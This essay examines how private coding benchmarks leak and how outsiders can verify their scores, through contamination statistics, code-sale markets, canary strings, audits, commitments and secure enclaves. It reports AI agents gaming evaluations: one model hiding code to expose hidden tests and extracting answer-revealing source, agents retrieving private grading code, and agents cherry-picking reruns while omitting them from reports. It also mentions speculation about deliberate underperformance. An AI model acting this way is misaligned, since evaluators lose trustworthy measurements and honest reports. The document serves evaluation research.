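Suppose an older model resolves 30% of the public tasks and 22% of the private ones, and a newer model resolves 60% and 45%. The gap has grown from 8 to 15 points. But percentage points are not equally easy to gain at every level, and gaps tend to be small when both scores are close to zero or to 100%. The odds ratio allows for this:

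older model: (0.30/0.70) / (0.22/0.78) = 1.52

newer model: (0.60/0.40) / (0.45/0.55) = 1.83

By this measure, the newer model's disadvantage on private code has grown much less. If the odds ratio had stayed at 1.52, the newer model would have scored 49.7% on the private tasks, so the shortfall to explain is 4.7 points rather than 7.

However, the odds ratio isn't always the right measure. If the two sets were equally hard except that faulty tests made about 27% of the private tasks impossible, both models' private scores would be about 73% of their public scores. The older model would score 22% and the newer one 44%, slightly less than the 45% it actually scored.

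| What stays constant between the models | Expected private score of the newer model | Actual score compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| The gap of 8 points | 52% | 7 points lower |
| The odds ratio of 1.52 | 49.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| The ratio of private to public score | 44% | 1 point higher |

The same four scores can therefore suggest a good deal of contamination, a little, or none. Calling the 4.7 points contamination requires several assumptions:

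- Both models had the same scaffold, limits and number of attempts on both sets, and neither could look up the fixes.
- The older model gained nothing from memory, or at least no more than its odds ratio already reflects.
- Without contamination, the difference between the sets would have left the odds ratio unchanged. This fails if the newer model improved more at the languages or kinds of work found in the public set, or if broken tasks limit one score more than the other.
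- The private tasks stayed private. If the newer model had seen them too, the comparison would understate the contamination.
- The change is too large to be chance.

The last assumption fails in this example if the sets are as large as Scale's, with 731 public and 276 private tasks. The newer model's odds ratio is 1.21 times the older one's, but the 95% range for that figure runs from about 0.8 to 1.9. This calculation treats the four scores as independent. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an evaluator with the results for each task could narrow the range somewhat.

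Scale's real scores resemble the invented ones. The gap almost doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, from 8.4 to 15.7 points, but the odds ratio rose only from 1.74 to 1.88. The scaffold and limits also changed. Muse Spark 1.1 has a larger gap in points than GPT-5 but a lower odds ratio, 1.50. These scores show no clear sign that the advantage on public code has grown since Scale released the tasks.

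### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Better evidence comes from studies that test for memorization directly or control for more of the other causes. An early one, *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* by Ahmed, Bird, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), compared models on open-source code and Microsoft's proprietary code. Performance on the proprietary code was little different for C# but significantly lower for C++. The researchers attributed the drop to differences in identifiers, the names of variables and functions. In some cases, adding examples to the prompt recovered some of the loss, which suggests that the models partly lacked information about the codebase's own conventions.

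The models in that study are long out of date, but the contrast between the two languages remains useful. Microsoft's C++ and C# code were both private, yet the models had much trouble only with the C++. An evaluator who tested just one language might have concluded either that models depend heavily on having seen the code or that they don't, depending on the language chosen.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues tested memory more directly by asking models to name the file to change without seeing the code. But this test does not measure how many extra tasks a model resolves because of memory. Scale could run the same test on its commercial tasks to find out how often models guess the right file from the description and common naming conventions alone. A much higher success rate on the public set would point to memory, provided the descriptions in both sets revealed equally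 much about which file to change.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on scores when they disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Renaming played a large part in their results, which fits Microsoft's finding that names mattered a great deal.

Applying the disguise to both public and private code would be more informative. Suppose it lowered a model's public score from 60% to 50% and its private score from 45% to 43%. The 2-point fall on private code, which the model could not have memorized, would be roughly the effect of the new names alone. About 8 of the 10 points lost on public code would then be due to familiarity. The remaining 7-point gap between the disguised sets would have to come mainly from differences in difficulty, broken tasks, or memory that survived the disguise.

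Scale could also make a simpler comparison with its held-out set of unreleased open-source tasks. Suppose a model scored 60% on the public set, 54% on the held-out set and 45% on the commercial set. If the two open-source sets were equally difficult, the 6-point drop between them would suggest exposure to the released tasks or tuning towards them. The further 9-point drop on the commercial set would combine the effects of familiarity with open-source code, the difficulty of the startups' tasks and any difference in the share of broken tasks. Without the held-out scores, outsiders can compare only the public and commercial results.

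## How private tasks become known to models

Any comparison of public and private scores assumes that the private tasks have stayed private, which becomes less likely the longer a test is in use. An AI developer may train a model on its own code, evaluators must show the code to every model they test, and a startup that has licensed its code once can often license it again. Even without a leak, scores can rise misleadingly if a developer keeps choosing the model version that does best on the same tasks.

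### Training on one's own code

An AI developer has a good reason to train on its own code, because the resulting model would be more useful to its staff. Whether this spoils a test depends on what the model learns and what the score is meant to measure. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, and a model that knows the company's codebase does help them more. But if a model remembers what caused each of the 41 bugs in the debugging evaluation, its score doesn't measure how well it would handle new bugs.

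Even if the test files are left out of the training data, a model could learn the answer from other internal material. In the invented example of a training run that resumed without restoring a counter, the repaired program contains a line that restores it, perhaps with a comment explaining why. The team probably also discussed the failure in a chat channel and wrote a report afterwards. A model trained on any of this could name the cause without reading the logs. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove every such trace or train only on internal material from before anyone found the bug.

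In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI urges developers to filter benchmarks out of their training data, but it does not say whether it trains on its own code. Developers that report a score on internal code in a system card should also state there whether they train on their own code and give the date of the newest internal material in the training data. Training on internal code can happen by accident, as with the Grok model trained on part of Cursor's code.

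A developer that knows this date can compare a model's scores on bugs fixed before and after it. A much lower score on the later bugs would suggest that the model remembers the earlier fixes. In a small test, though, only a very large drop would be distinguishable from chance. If 20 of the 41 bugs were fixed before the date and 21 after, and the model's true success rate was 78% on both groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 25 points.

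### What a hosted model receives

Most leading models run on their providers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the provider everything the model processes. For a coding agent, this includes the task description, every file the agent opens and the output of every command it runs. By the end of a long run, the provider may have received much of the relevant code and the agent's attempted solution.

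The gold patch and hidden tests normally stay with the evaluator, but using an AI grader can expose them. In Meta's Benchmark Factory, GPT-5.5 compares each submitted patch with the gold patch, so another company's model receives the reference solutions. Evaluators also disclose similar material when they ask a hosted model to write task descriptions or check the tests.

Tasks drawn from developers' sessions with AI assistants, as in Harvest and CursorBench, have another weakness because a model has already worked on them. If that model was hosted, its provider received the request and helped produce the solution, perhaps months before anyone chose the session as a task. The terms that covered the original session therefore matter as much as those that cover the test.

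Two parts of those terms are especially important: whether the provider may train on the data it receives, and how long it keeps that data. Long storage is risky even when training is banned, since staff may read stored code, attackers may steal it, and the provider may include it in a dataset by mistake. Coding assistants can involve two companies, one that makes the assistant and one that runs the model, each with its own terms. The same provider may also have different terms for personal subscriptions and business contracts.

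In ChatGPT's first year, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but not on what they sent through the API, the interface for other programs. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) documented how often researchers overlooked this difference. Of 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 had used the website. The researchers behind those 90 papers had given OpenAI more than 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, in some cases with the correct answers. Users could opt out of training, but the team found no sign that any of these researchers had.

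The figure of 4.7 million is an estimate of what OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows how much it did use. The estimate may be too high because Balloccu and colleagues generally counted the whole dataset when a paper didn't report how much of it was used. It may also be too low, because they counted only the largest amount when several papers used different amounts of the same dataset.

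Their explanation of why such leaks are hard to undo applies even more to coding agents. A provider that wants to remove a benchmark from its training data can search for the original text, but this can miss test questions because users surround them with instructions and sometimes alter or shorten them. A coding session breaks the code up further, into search results, parts of files and error messages. The instructions also make the material more useful for training, because they specify what the model should do with it.

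Researchers used the ChatGPT website much less after OpenAI opened the API in March 2023, but some kept using the website until September, often because it was free. A company could make the same mistake today if an engineer tried one of its evaluation tasks in a personal account, even if the official evaluation ran under a strict contract.

Evaluators can avoid sending private code to a provider by running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. For closed models, evaluators need either a contract that forbids training on the code and limits how long the provider can store it, or secure hardware that hides the code from the provider. Checking whether tasks have leaked can also expose them. OpenAI's method for probing models' memory gives the questioning model the gold patch and tests, so an evaluator who used it on private tasks would have to run that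 model in-house or reveal the answers to its provider.

### The market for private code

AI companies now buy private code. 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reproduces an email in which Google offers to pay Android developers for their apps' code, including abandoned projects. The licence is non-exclusive, so developers can sell the same code elsewhere. Google lists "coding evals and benchmarks" among the uses it has found for real-world code, and a page linked from the email describes partnerships to improve its AI products. The same purchase could therefore supply both training data and test tasks, and Google would have to keep the two separate.

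Much of the supply comes from failed startups. In April 2026, SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut down their businesses, opened a marketplace where they can license their source code. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, cites a Forbes report that SimpleClosure had arranged nearly 100 data sales in the previous year, for $10,000 to $100,000 per company. The marketplace had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for the code of a cryptocurrency startup and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workspace data, including Slack messages.

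Some brokers license the same code to several AI developers. In *Would you license your old/dead codebase as AI training data for $10k?*, Hansel_hud_gtm_guy, who works with the broker HUD, writes that AI developers pay up to $10,000 for a private codebase with a long history and several contributors, and that the owner can license it to more than one of them. According to the post, HUD arranged "a couple million" in transactions in a month. That would be about 200 licences if every transaction were for a codebase at the top price, though the figure comes from a post meant to attract sellers. Even a founder who only wants a valuation has to let HUD examine the code, and HUD may keep the data for up to 30 days.

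Larger companies' code is also for sale. Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' data with a $10 million bid. That archive contains about 30 million lines of code, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Some sellers may not own what they offer. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds environments for training agents, said a group had offered him a large company's codebase for millions of dollars. He concluded that the group had no right to sell it, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*.

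These sales matter for SWE-Bench Pro because its commercial set comes from startups. A buyer of one of those repositories would get the original fixes and the developers' tests, but not the descriptions Scale's annotators wrote. The buyer could then turn the commits into training tasks, much as Scale turned them into test tasks. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that such problems can be used for training as well as evaluation. A buyer of the startup's Slack archive might learn more than the annotators knew. In the invented billing example, it would have the Tuesday thread that explained why customers needed a credit.

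A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk could grow. Suppose each of the 18 startups has a 10% chance per year, independent of the others, of selling its code to a particular AI developer or making it public. After two years, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 98%

On average, 19% of the repositories would be exposed, or about 52 of the 276 tasks. If a model solved 90% of the exposed tasks and would otherwise have solved 50%, its total score would be nearly 8 points too high. That is almost as large as GPT-5's gap between the public and commercial sets in Scale's original runs. The 10% figure is invented. The risk would be much lower for any repositories that Scale bought outright or licensed exclusively.

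A sale to one AI developer also makes comparisons between models unfair, because only that developer's models benefit. An evaluator can ask for exclusive rights, but the owner will want to be paid for the buyers it has to turn away. At HUD's top price, giving up three further licences would cost a startup $30,000. A cheaper option is to require the owner to tell the evaluator before selling, publishing or transferring the code, so that the evaluator can retire the tasks in time.

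Brokers and AI developers could help by checking code for an evaluator's test files before they sell it or train on it. The evaluator could give them fingerprints of those files, which are short codes calculated from the files that do not reveal their contents. An exact fingerprint no longer matches once somebody edits the file, so the check would also need to cover smaller pieces of code.

An owner can also release its code as open source, or pass it on when another company acquires the business. An open-source release is easier to notice than a private sale because the evaluator can search for distinctive function names. An acquisition may be reported publicly without any mention of what happens to the code, and an acquirer that develops AI may add the code to its own training data.

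### How quickly unpublished work expires

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that no longer works for newer models because its answer is now public. Agents had to invent a method for improving a trained language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

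Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slow training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up these results. Their more recent training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", a name it had not been given. It got the highest score of any model by partly recreating the published technique, and did not mention where the idea came from.

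The paper appeared in January 2026, about eight months before Astra's release. Anyone who compared the four scores without checking what the models had already learned might have concluded that AI was getting better at inventing methods. The researchers published the paper themselves, so nothing private leaked, but an unpublished research question, like a private task, stops being an uncontaminated test once models can learn the answer.

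Knowing the answer did not enable either newer model to match the paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the full text of the paper. Other evaluators could similarly give an agent the solutions to private tasks to estimate how much a leak would raise its score. If the agent resolves 50% of the tasks normally and 95% after reading the gold patches, a leak could raise its score a great deal. If the second figure is only 55%, most failures have causes other than not knowing the solution, and a leak would raise the score less.

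### Answers that agents find during a test

An agent may also obtain private material while an evaluator is testing it. OpenAI has reported that agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026. Hidden tests are especially useful to an agent because they show exactly what its solution must do. The leak can also affect later evaluations if the agent leaves notes that other agents can read, or if a developer trains on the record of its work. The evaluator should therefore retire the affected tasks as well as discard the scores.

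An isolated environment reduces this risk if it has no connection to the internet, other agents or the grading system, and if its copy of the project history ends before the fix. The evaluator can run the hidden tests elsewhere once the agent has finished. Isolation does not protect code that the evaluator sends to a hosted model.

### Choosing the version with the best score

A developer usually tests many versions of a model before releasing one. If it chooses the version with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. For k equally able versions whose errors are independent, the average exaggeration is about

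c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. The number c depends only on k and gives the typical distance of the highest of k random scores from the average, measured in standard errors. The table uses a true rate of 50%.

| Versions tested | c | Exaggeration on 41 tasks | Exaggeration on 276 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14.6 points | 5.6 points |
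| 100 | 2.51 | 19.6 points | 7.5 points |

The best of 20 identical versions would appear to solve almost 65% of 41 tasks, the size of OpenAI's debugging evaluation, and just under 56% of 276 tasks, the size of Scale's commercial set. Picking the version with the highest score fits the choice to the test, even if no version had access to any of the answers.

The real effect is smaller because all the versions attempt the same tasks. The formula treats each score as coming from a fresh selection of tasks, so it includes the luck of getting an easy selection. With shared tasks, an easy selection helps every version equally and does not affect which one wins. Suppose every version always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves another 40%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Only the last 20% can produce differences between the versions' scores, and the exaggeration in the best score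 among 20 versions falls to about 6.5 points on 41 tasks and 2.5 points on 276.

Real versions differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. They may also differ in which tasks they can solve. Running the winner again on the same tasks would remove the luck of a single attempt, but not the advantage of happening to suit those tasks. To remove that advantage, the developer needs tasks that weren't used to choose the version. It could select a version on half of the commercial set and report its score on the other half, though the margin of error would be about 1.4 times as wide.

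In a test of dangerous capabilities, selection could favor low scores instead of high ones. If a developer tested 20 versions and released one that scored below a safety threshold, that version might have scored low by chance rather than because it was less capable. Publishing the number of versions tested and all their scores would let readers judge this.

Agents can exploit the same kind of luck on their own. In the Epoch AI experiment, Sol and Fable 5 repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, although the records of their work show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention its own. Owen and Bye left these gains out of their results.

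Limiting the number of runs helps against selection, and so does reporting less detail. A developer that learns only whether a model passed a threshold has less to tune towards than one that sees the result for every task. It also has less to learn from, which is a drawback if the test is meant to improve the model. A company could use one set of private tasks freely during development and keep another for a single run before release.

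### Whether copyleft keeps code out of training data

SWE-Bench Pro relies on copyleft licences to keep its public set out of training data, and on both licences and secrecy for its held-out set. Deng and colleagues argue that these licences create legal barriers to commercial training on the code. They may well persuade a cautious company to leave the code out. But the duty to share applies when somebody distributes the code or software based on it, and it is disputed whether a trained model counts as either. If the law allows training without the copyright owner's permission, the licence's conditions may not matter.

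The licence also applies only to the project's code, so a model could still learn from forums, blog posts and issue discussions that it does not cover, where users may describe a bug and its solution. Other people may copy parts of the code into their own projects without the licence notice, and a developer that filters by licence would miss those copies.

OpenAI found some contamination when it probed models' memory of SWE-Bench Pro for its February 2026 audit, so the copyleft licences had not kept all of the benchmark out of training data. The contamination was much rarer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. Copyleft may have helped, but there are other explanations. SWE-Bench Pro's patches average more than 100 lines, which makes them far harder to recite than a two-line change to Django. The benchmark was also only five months old, and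 fewer people had discussed its tasks online.

A fairer test would compare copyleft projects with permissively licensed ones of similar age and popularity, using patches of similar length. Until somebody does this, a copyleft licence is a reason to expect less contamination, but it isn't enough to assume that models haven't seen a public task.

### Marker strings, contracts and fresh tasks

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique piece of random text that an evaluator puts in a test's files. Before training, AI developers can search for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting benchmarks posted online.

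The method works best for whole files that a developer collects by accident. An agent that opens only the middle of a file will not send the marker to the provider, and someone who copies a single function will not copy the marker with it. Brokers who clean code before a sale may delete it, because a random string looks like a password or access key. A model's failure to complete the string is weak evidence that the file was absent from its training data, since models do not memorize all of that data. For private code, the owner would also have to add the marker before anyone else received a copy.

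Evaluators can make markers more informative by putting a different one in each recipient's copy of the code, such as a harmless constant in an unused function. If a model later reproduced one of these constants, the evaluator would know which copy had leaked. This evidence makes contracts easier to enforce, because without it the evaluator may suspect a breach but be unable to show who was responsible.

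| Defence | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | Accidental training on whole files | Fragments and cleaned copies lose them |
| Contract terms | Training by providers, and resale by owners | Breaches are hard to detect |
| Isolated environments | Agents that look for answers | Hosted models still receive code |
| Limits on runs | Selection by score | They do not stop text from leaking |
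| Rotation of tasks | Leaks that nobody has noticed | New tasks cost money and make scores harder to compare |

Rotation is the only one of these that works without anybody knowing how or whether a task leaked. But it is not enough if the codebase has been sold. The buyer has the whole history, so a new task taken from an old commit would be just as exposed as the one it replaced. The evaluator needs changes made after the sale, which a startup that has shut down cannot supply. A company that still works on its code can supply new tasks indefinitely, although a buyer's models would remain familiar with the older code around them.

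When an evaluator replaces tasks, it can keep scores comparable by running the same models on the old and new tasks, as Cursor did with CursorBench. It can also replace a fraction of the tasks at a time and report scores on the old and new ones separately. If a new model does much better than its predecessors on the old tasks but not on the new ones, the old tasks may have leaked. The evaluator can then check the transcripts for details the agent could not have found in the code, such as the name of a function that does not exist yet.

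## How outsiders can check results they cannot rerun

Anyone who doubts a score on a public benchmark can rerun the test. To do so independently, they need the tasks, the code the agent works on, and an environment to run it in. They also need the grader (the hidden tests, or the model and instructions that judge solutions), the scaffold with its limits and settings, and the exact version of the model. The table shows what the owners of three sets of private tasks disclose.

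| Needed for a rerun | SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set | OpenAI's internal tests | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number, and how Scale made them | General descriptions, and the number for some tests | General description |
| Code | No | No | No |
| Environment | How engineers built it | Outline only | No |
| Grader | The rule for passing, but not the tests | Type of grader for some tests | That AI agents do the grading |
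| Scaffold | Name of an open-source scaffold, but unclear limits | Outline of the tools for some tests | Cursor's own agent |
| Model version | Name and date | Name | Name and effort setting |

The same model name can refer to different versions. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from recent versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores in earlier system cards.

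Owners could record much more without revealing any tasks. *GUIGuard-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies stricter rules to its private part, tying each run to fixed model settings and fixed versions of the dataset, evaluation code, prompts and judge model. Outsiders see only totals, but they can tell whether two scores come from the same test.

The owners have good reasons to keep the rest secret. A startup's code may be most of what it has to sell, and Scale says it cannot legally release that code. OpenAI's research bugs could show competitors how it trains its models. Publishing a task built around a security flaw could help an attacker if the same flaw remained elsewhere in the code. Secrecy also keeps a test useful for longer, since later models could learn the causes of OpenAI's 41 bugs if the company published them. *Ensuring mutual privacy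 is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing must protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tasks, and that current arrangements protect the tasks particularly poorly.

### Correct scores, sound tests and justified conclusions

A rerun mainly checks whether the owner calculated the score correctly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reran the public set of SWE-Bench Pro on three sizes of GPT-5.4. After CAIS fixed several problems in the setup, its scores with OpenAI's Codex scaffold differed from those OpenAI had reported by 0.3 to 3.7 points. With a bare command-line scaffold, the smallest model scored 15 points lower than OpenAI reported.

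A correctly calculated score can still come from an unsound test. OpenAI later judged about 30% of those public tasks to be broken, and a rerun would reproduce their flaws. Even a sound test may not support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, near-perfect scores on Monorepo-Bench did not mean a model could do a research engineer's job.

With private tasks, outsiders can do little more than look for inconsistencies in what the owner publishes. Scale Labs gives two public scores for Claude Opus 4.1 in the same post, 23.1% and 22.7%, a difference of about three tasks. Of the six commercial scores that Deng and colleagues report, five match a whole number of solved tasks out of 276. The exception is GPT-5's 15.7% at the high setting, since 43 solved tasks would be 15.6% and 44 would be 15.9%. Scale may have averaged several runs, or left out two tasks that failed to run (43 out of 274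 is 15.7%). Neither discrepancy matters much, but only Scale can explain them.

So outsiders must mostly rely on the owner for the calculation, the quality of the tasks and the interpretation. An owner with a product to sell also benefits from a high score, and can often choose the settings that produce one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks but first on CursorBench when every model used its default setting in Cursor. Composer 2.5 was slightly behind two rivals in the comparison described earlier.

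OpenAI may find a low score on a safety test more convenient, because a model that reaches its High threshold needs stronger safeguards, which cost money and can delay a release. The company nevertheless announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the threshold for self-improvement, and it withdrew OPQA after finding fault with its own tasks. Both actions are evidence of good faith, but OpenAI still writes the tests, grades them and decides what counts as High.

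### The mistakes in the GPT-5.5 card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published on April 23, 2026, names the wrong model in its conclusion on self-improvement. It says the results let OpenAI rule out High capability "for GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model. The results that follow do include GPT-5.5, so OpenAI probably reused a paragraph from the earlier card and forgot to change the name.

The conclusion in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) originally named the wrong model. Readers pointed out the mistake online, and the current web version names the right one. The card's update note, dated April 24, mentions only new information about API safeguards, so someone who reads the card now cannot tell that the conclusion was changed.

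The readers also discussed an apparent mistake in the Monorepo-Bench chart, which OpenAI seems to have replaced. One reader had mistaken another model's bar for GPT-5.5's, but thought the new chart made little difference overall.

They were more puzzled by the scores. GPT-5.5 did well on other benchmarks, but by one reader's count it beat its predecessor on only one of the four self-improvement tests, did about as well on two and did worse on the other. Suggested explanations included that the model deliberately underperformed and that OpenAI lacked an incentive to seek high scores on these tests.

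A less sinister explanation is that Monorepo-Bench was saturated and OPQA contained unsolvable problems, which OpenAI disclosed in July. This may be only part of the explanation, since GPT-5.5 also did not improve significantly on the debugging evaluation.

Readers caught the wrong name because it contradicted the rest of the page. They could not have discovered the unsolvable problems from a chart of scores. They also could not have noticed if OpenAI had tested the wrong version of GPT-5.5 and reported that version's scores consistently throughout the card.

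### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon using METR's own tasks, as it had for o1. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw reasoning. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

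| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI gave it from other benchmarks, which METR does not name.

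METR's judgement still has some value, because its staff know how such tests go wrong and could compare OpenAI's scores with what they had seen the model do. But that judgement does not independently confirm the scores. If OpenAI's tests made the model look too weak, METR's conclusion could contain the same error.

Errors in scores that METR did not produce itself matter more when a model is close to a threshold. The Critical threshold is so high that a moderate error in a few benchmarks would probably not have changed METR's verdict. Such scores would have been a poor basis for deciding whether a model was one or two bugs short of the High threshold. METR gave no verdict on High, so OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below that level rests on the company's own assessment.

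### Outside auditors and their own tasks

An owner can let an auditor inspect private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could rerun some of them, look for broken tests, and check whether the owner left out any unfavourable runs. The public would see the auditor's conclusions but not the code, and would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence.

The terms of the agreement affect how far outsiders can trust that verdict. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight. A stronger agreement would let the owner remove specific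 secrets but not block the verdict.

Testers can also bring their own private tasks, so that the developer neither chooses the tasks nor grades the results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own FrontierCyber benchmark, and the model solved 19 of 197 challenges. The UK AI Security Institute used its own simulated company networks, and the model completed one attack in 7 of 10 attempts. METR's experience shows that such tasks still need protection against cheating. The public usually cannot inspect these tasks either, so it has to trust the tester instead of the developer.

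Outside testers also depend on the developer for the right version of the model. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, it could not verify the final configuration because of a problem with the version OpenAI had provided. Testers can use their own tasks to check whether a model's general ability fits what OpenAI reports, but not to measure how well it handles OpenAI's code.

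### Committing to the tasks in advance

An owner can publish a hash of the task files before the test to show later that it did not change them after seeing the results. A hash is a fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the files. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) recommends this for an exam-style event, where the organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, fix the entries before anyone saw the tasks, and release everything after the scoring.

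A plain hash can reveal what a benchmark contains if others may have copies of the code. Somebody who had bought the same startup's repository could hash a test file and confirm that it was in the benchmark. The owner can prevent this by including secret random text in the calculation. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes its two essential properties: it reveals nothing about the contents, and its maker cannot later open it to show different contents. A developer can commit to a model in the same way, which makes it harder to pass an audit with one model and release another. The developer should commit before seeing the tasks, or it could adjust the model to fit them.

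A commitment does not show that the tasks are good or that the owner calculated the score correctly. An owner could also commit to ten sets of tasks and reveal only the one with the most favorable result. To rule this out, the owner would have to announce beforehand how many sets it will use and promise to report the results of all of them.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, combine commitments with spot checks of quality. The owner commits to each task separately, an auditor picks some at random, and the owner opens only those. If a share a of the tasks is sound, the chance that all k tasks in the sample are sound is about

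aᵏ

If 30% of the commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, a sample of ten would include at least one broken task 97.2% of the time. But finding one would not be strong evidence of a problem, since every large benchmark probably has a few. With a sample of 50, an auditor could estimate the share of broken tasks to within about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 30% from 5%. Scale would have to show one auditor less than a fifth of the set.

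If the auditor picks the sample privately, outsiders have to trust that it was random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how election officials and others avoid this problem by fixing the full list before the random number used to draw the sample becomes public. If both sides stick to the result, neither can steer the choice towards convenient tasks.

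The owner could still show the auditor good tasks and use worse ones in the real test. Rajore and colleagues therefore require proof that the tasks in the evaluation match the commitment.

### Releasing retired tasks or a public companion set

Once an owner has stopped using a task, publishing it no longer shortens the test's useful life. Outsiders can then look for flaws and reconsider old scores. OpenAI, for example, could publish short descriptions of the 20 OPQA problems, mark the unsolvable ones and give each model's result on the rest. It could remove details that reveal its methods, much as Google redacted the two bug reports it published.

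Retired tasks are not always representative of the ones that replace them, and an owner may retire the worst ones first. Publishing a random selection would help, as long as the owner had committed to the full list beforehand. Retiring tasks from Scale's commercial set would not remove the legal obstacle to publishing them. Scale would need agreements that allow publication after a fixed period, and a startup still in business might refuse.

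A public companion set lets outsiders examine the method while the private tasks are still in use. SWE-Bench Pro has one, and the audits of its public tasks are the best available evidence about the flaws in its commercial tasks. OpenAI could do something similar by applying the method behind its pull-request tests to code it has already published, such as its command-line version of Codex. Outsiders could then judge the task descriptions and the grading. They would still have to trust that OpenAI prepared the private tasks with the same care and that the private scores are correct.

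### Testing inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. The task owner and the model owner each check this fingerprint before sending their encrypted files. The test runs in the enclave, which releases only the agreed results, such as a total score.

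*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that also publishes a signed record linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the evaluation code. Its enclave ran on ordinary processors, so it had to use a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a coding agent would take about 15 hours to write 100,000 tokens.

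Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of ordinary inference on a graphics chip, but this leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. In their price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip.

Newer graphics chips have removed most of this slowdown. When Rajore and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an Nvidia H100 in secure mode, processing took about 1% longer than without it.

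The harder problem has been persuading companies to put valuable models into such a system. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot that involved the UK institute and Anthropic but used an openly available model as a stand-in. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), it was GPT-2, and the test had five rows of data.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial with its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. One set of private prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The nonprofit AVERI encrypted these prompts and evaluated the model's answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the prompts.

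According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI had to accept software it could not fully inspect. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running in it, so any evaluator would have had to trust Google in part.

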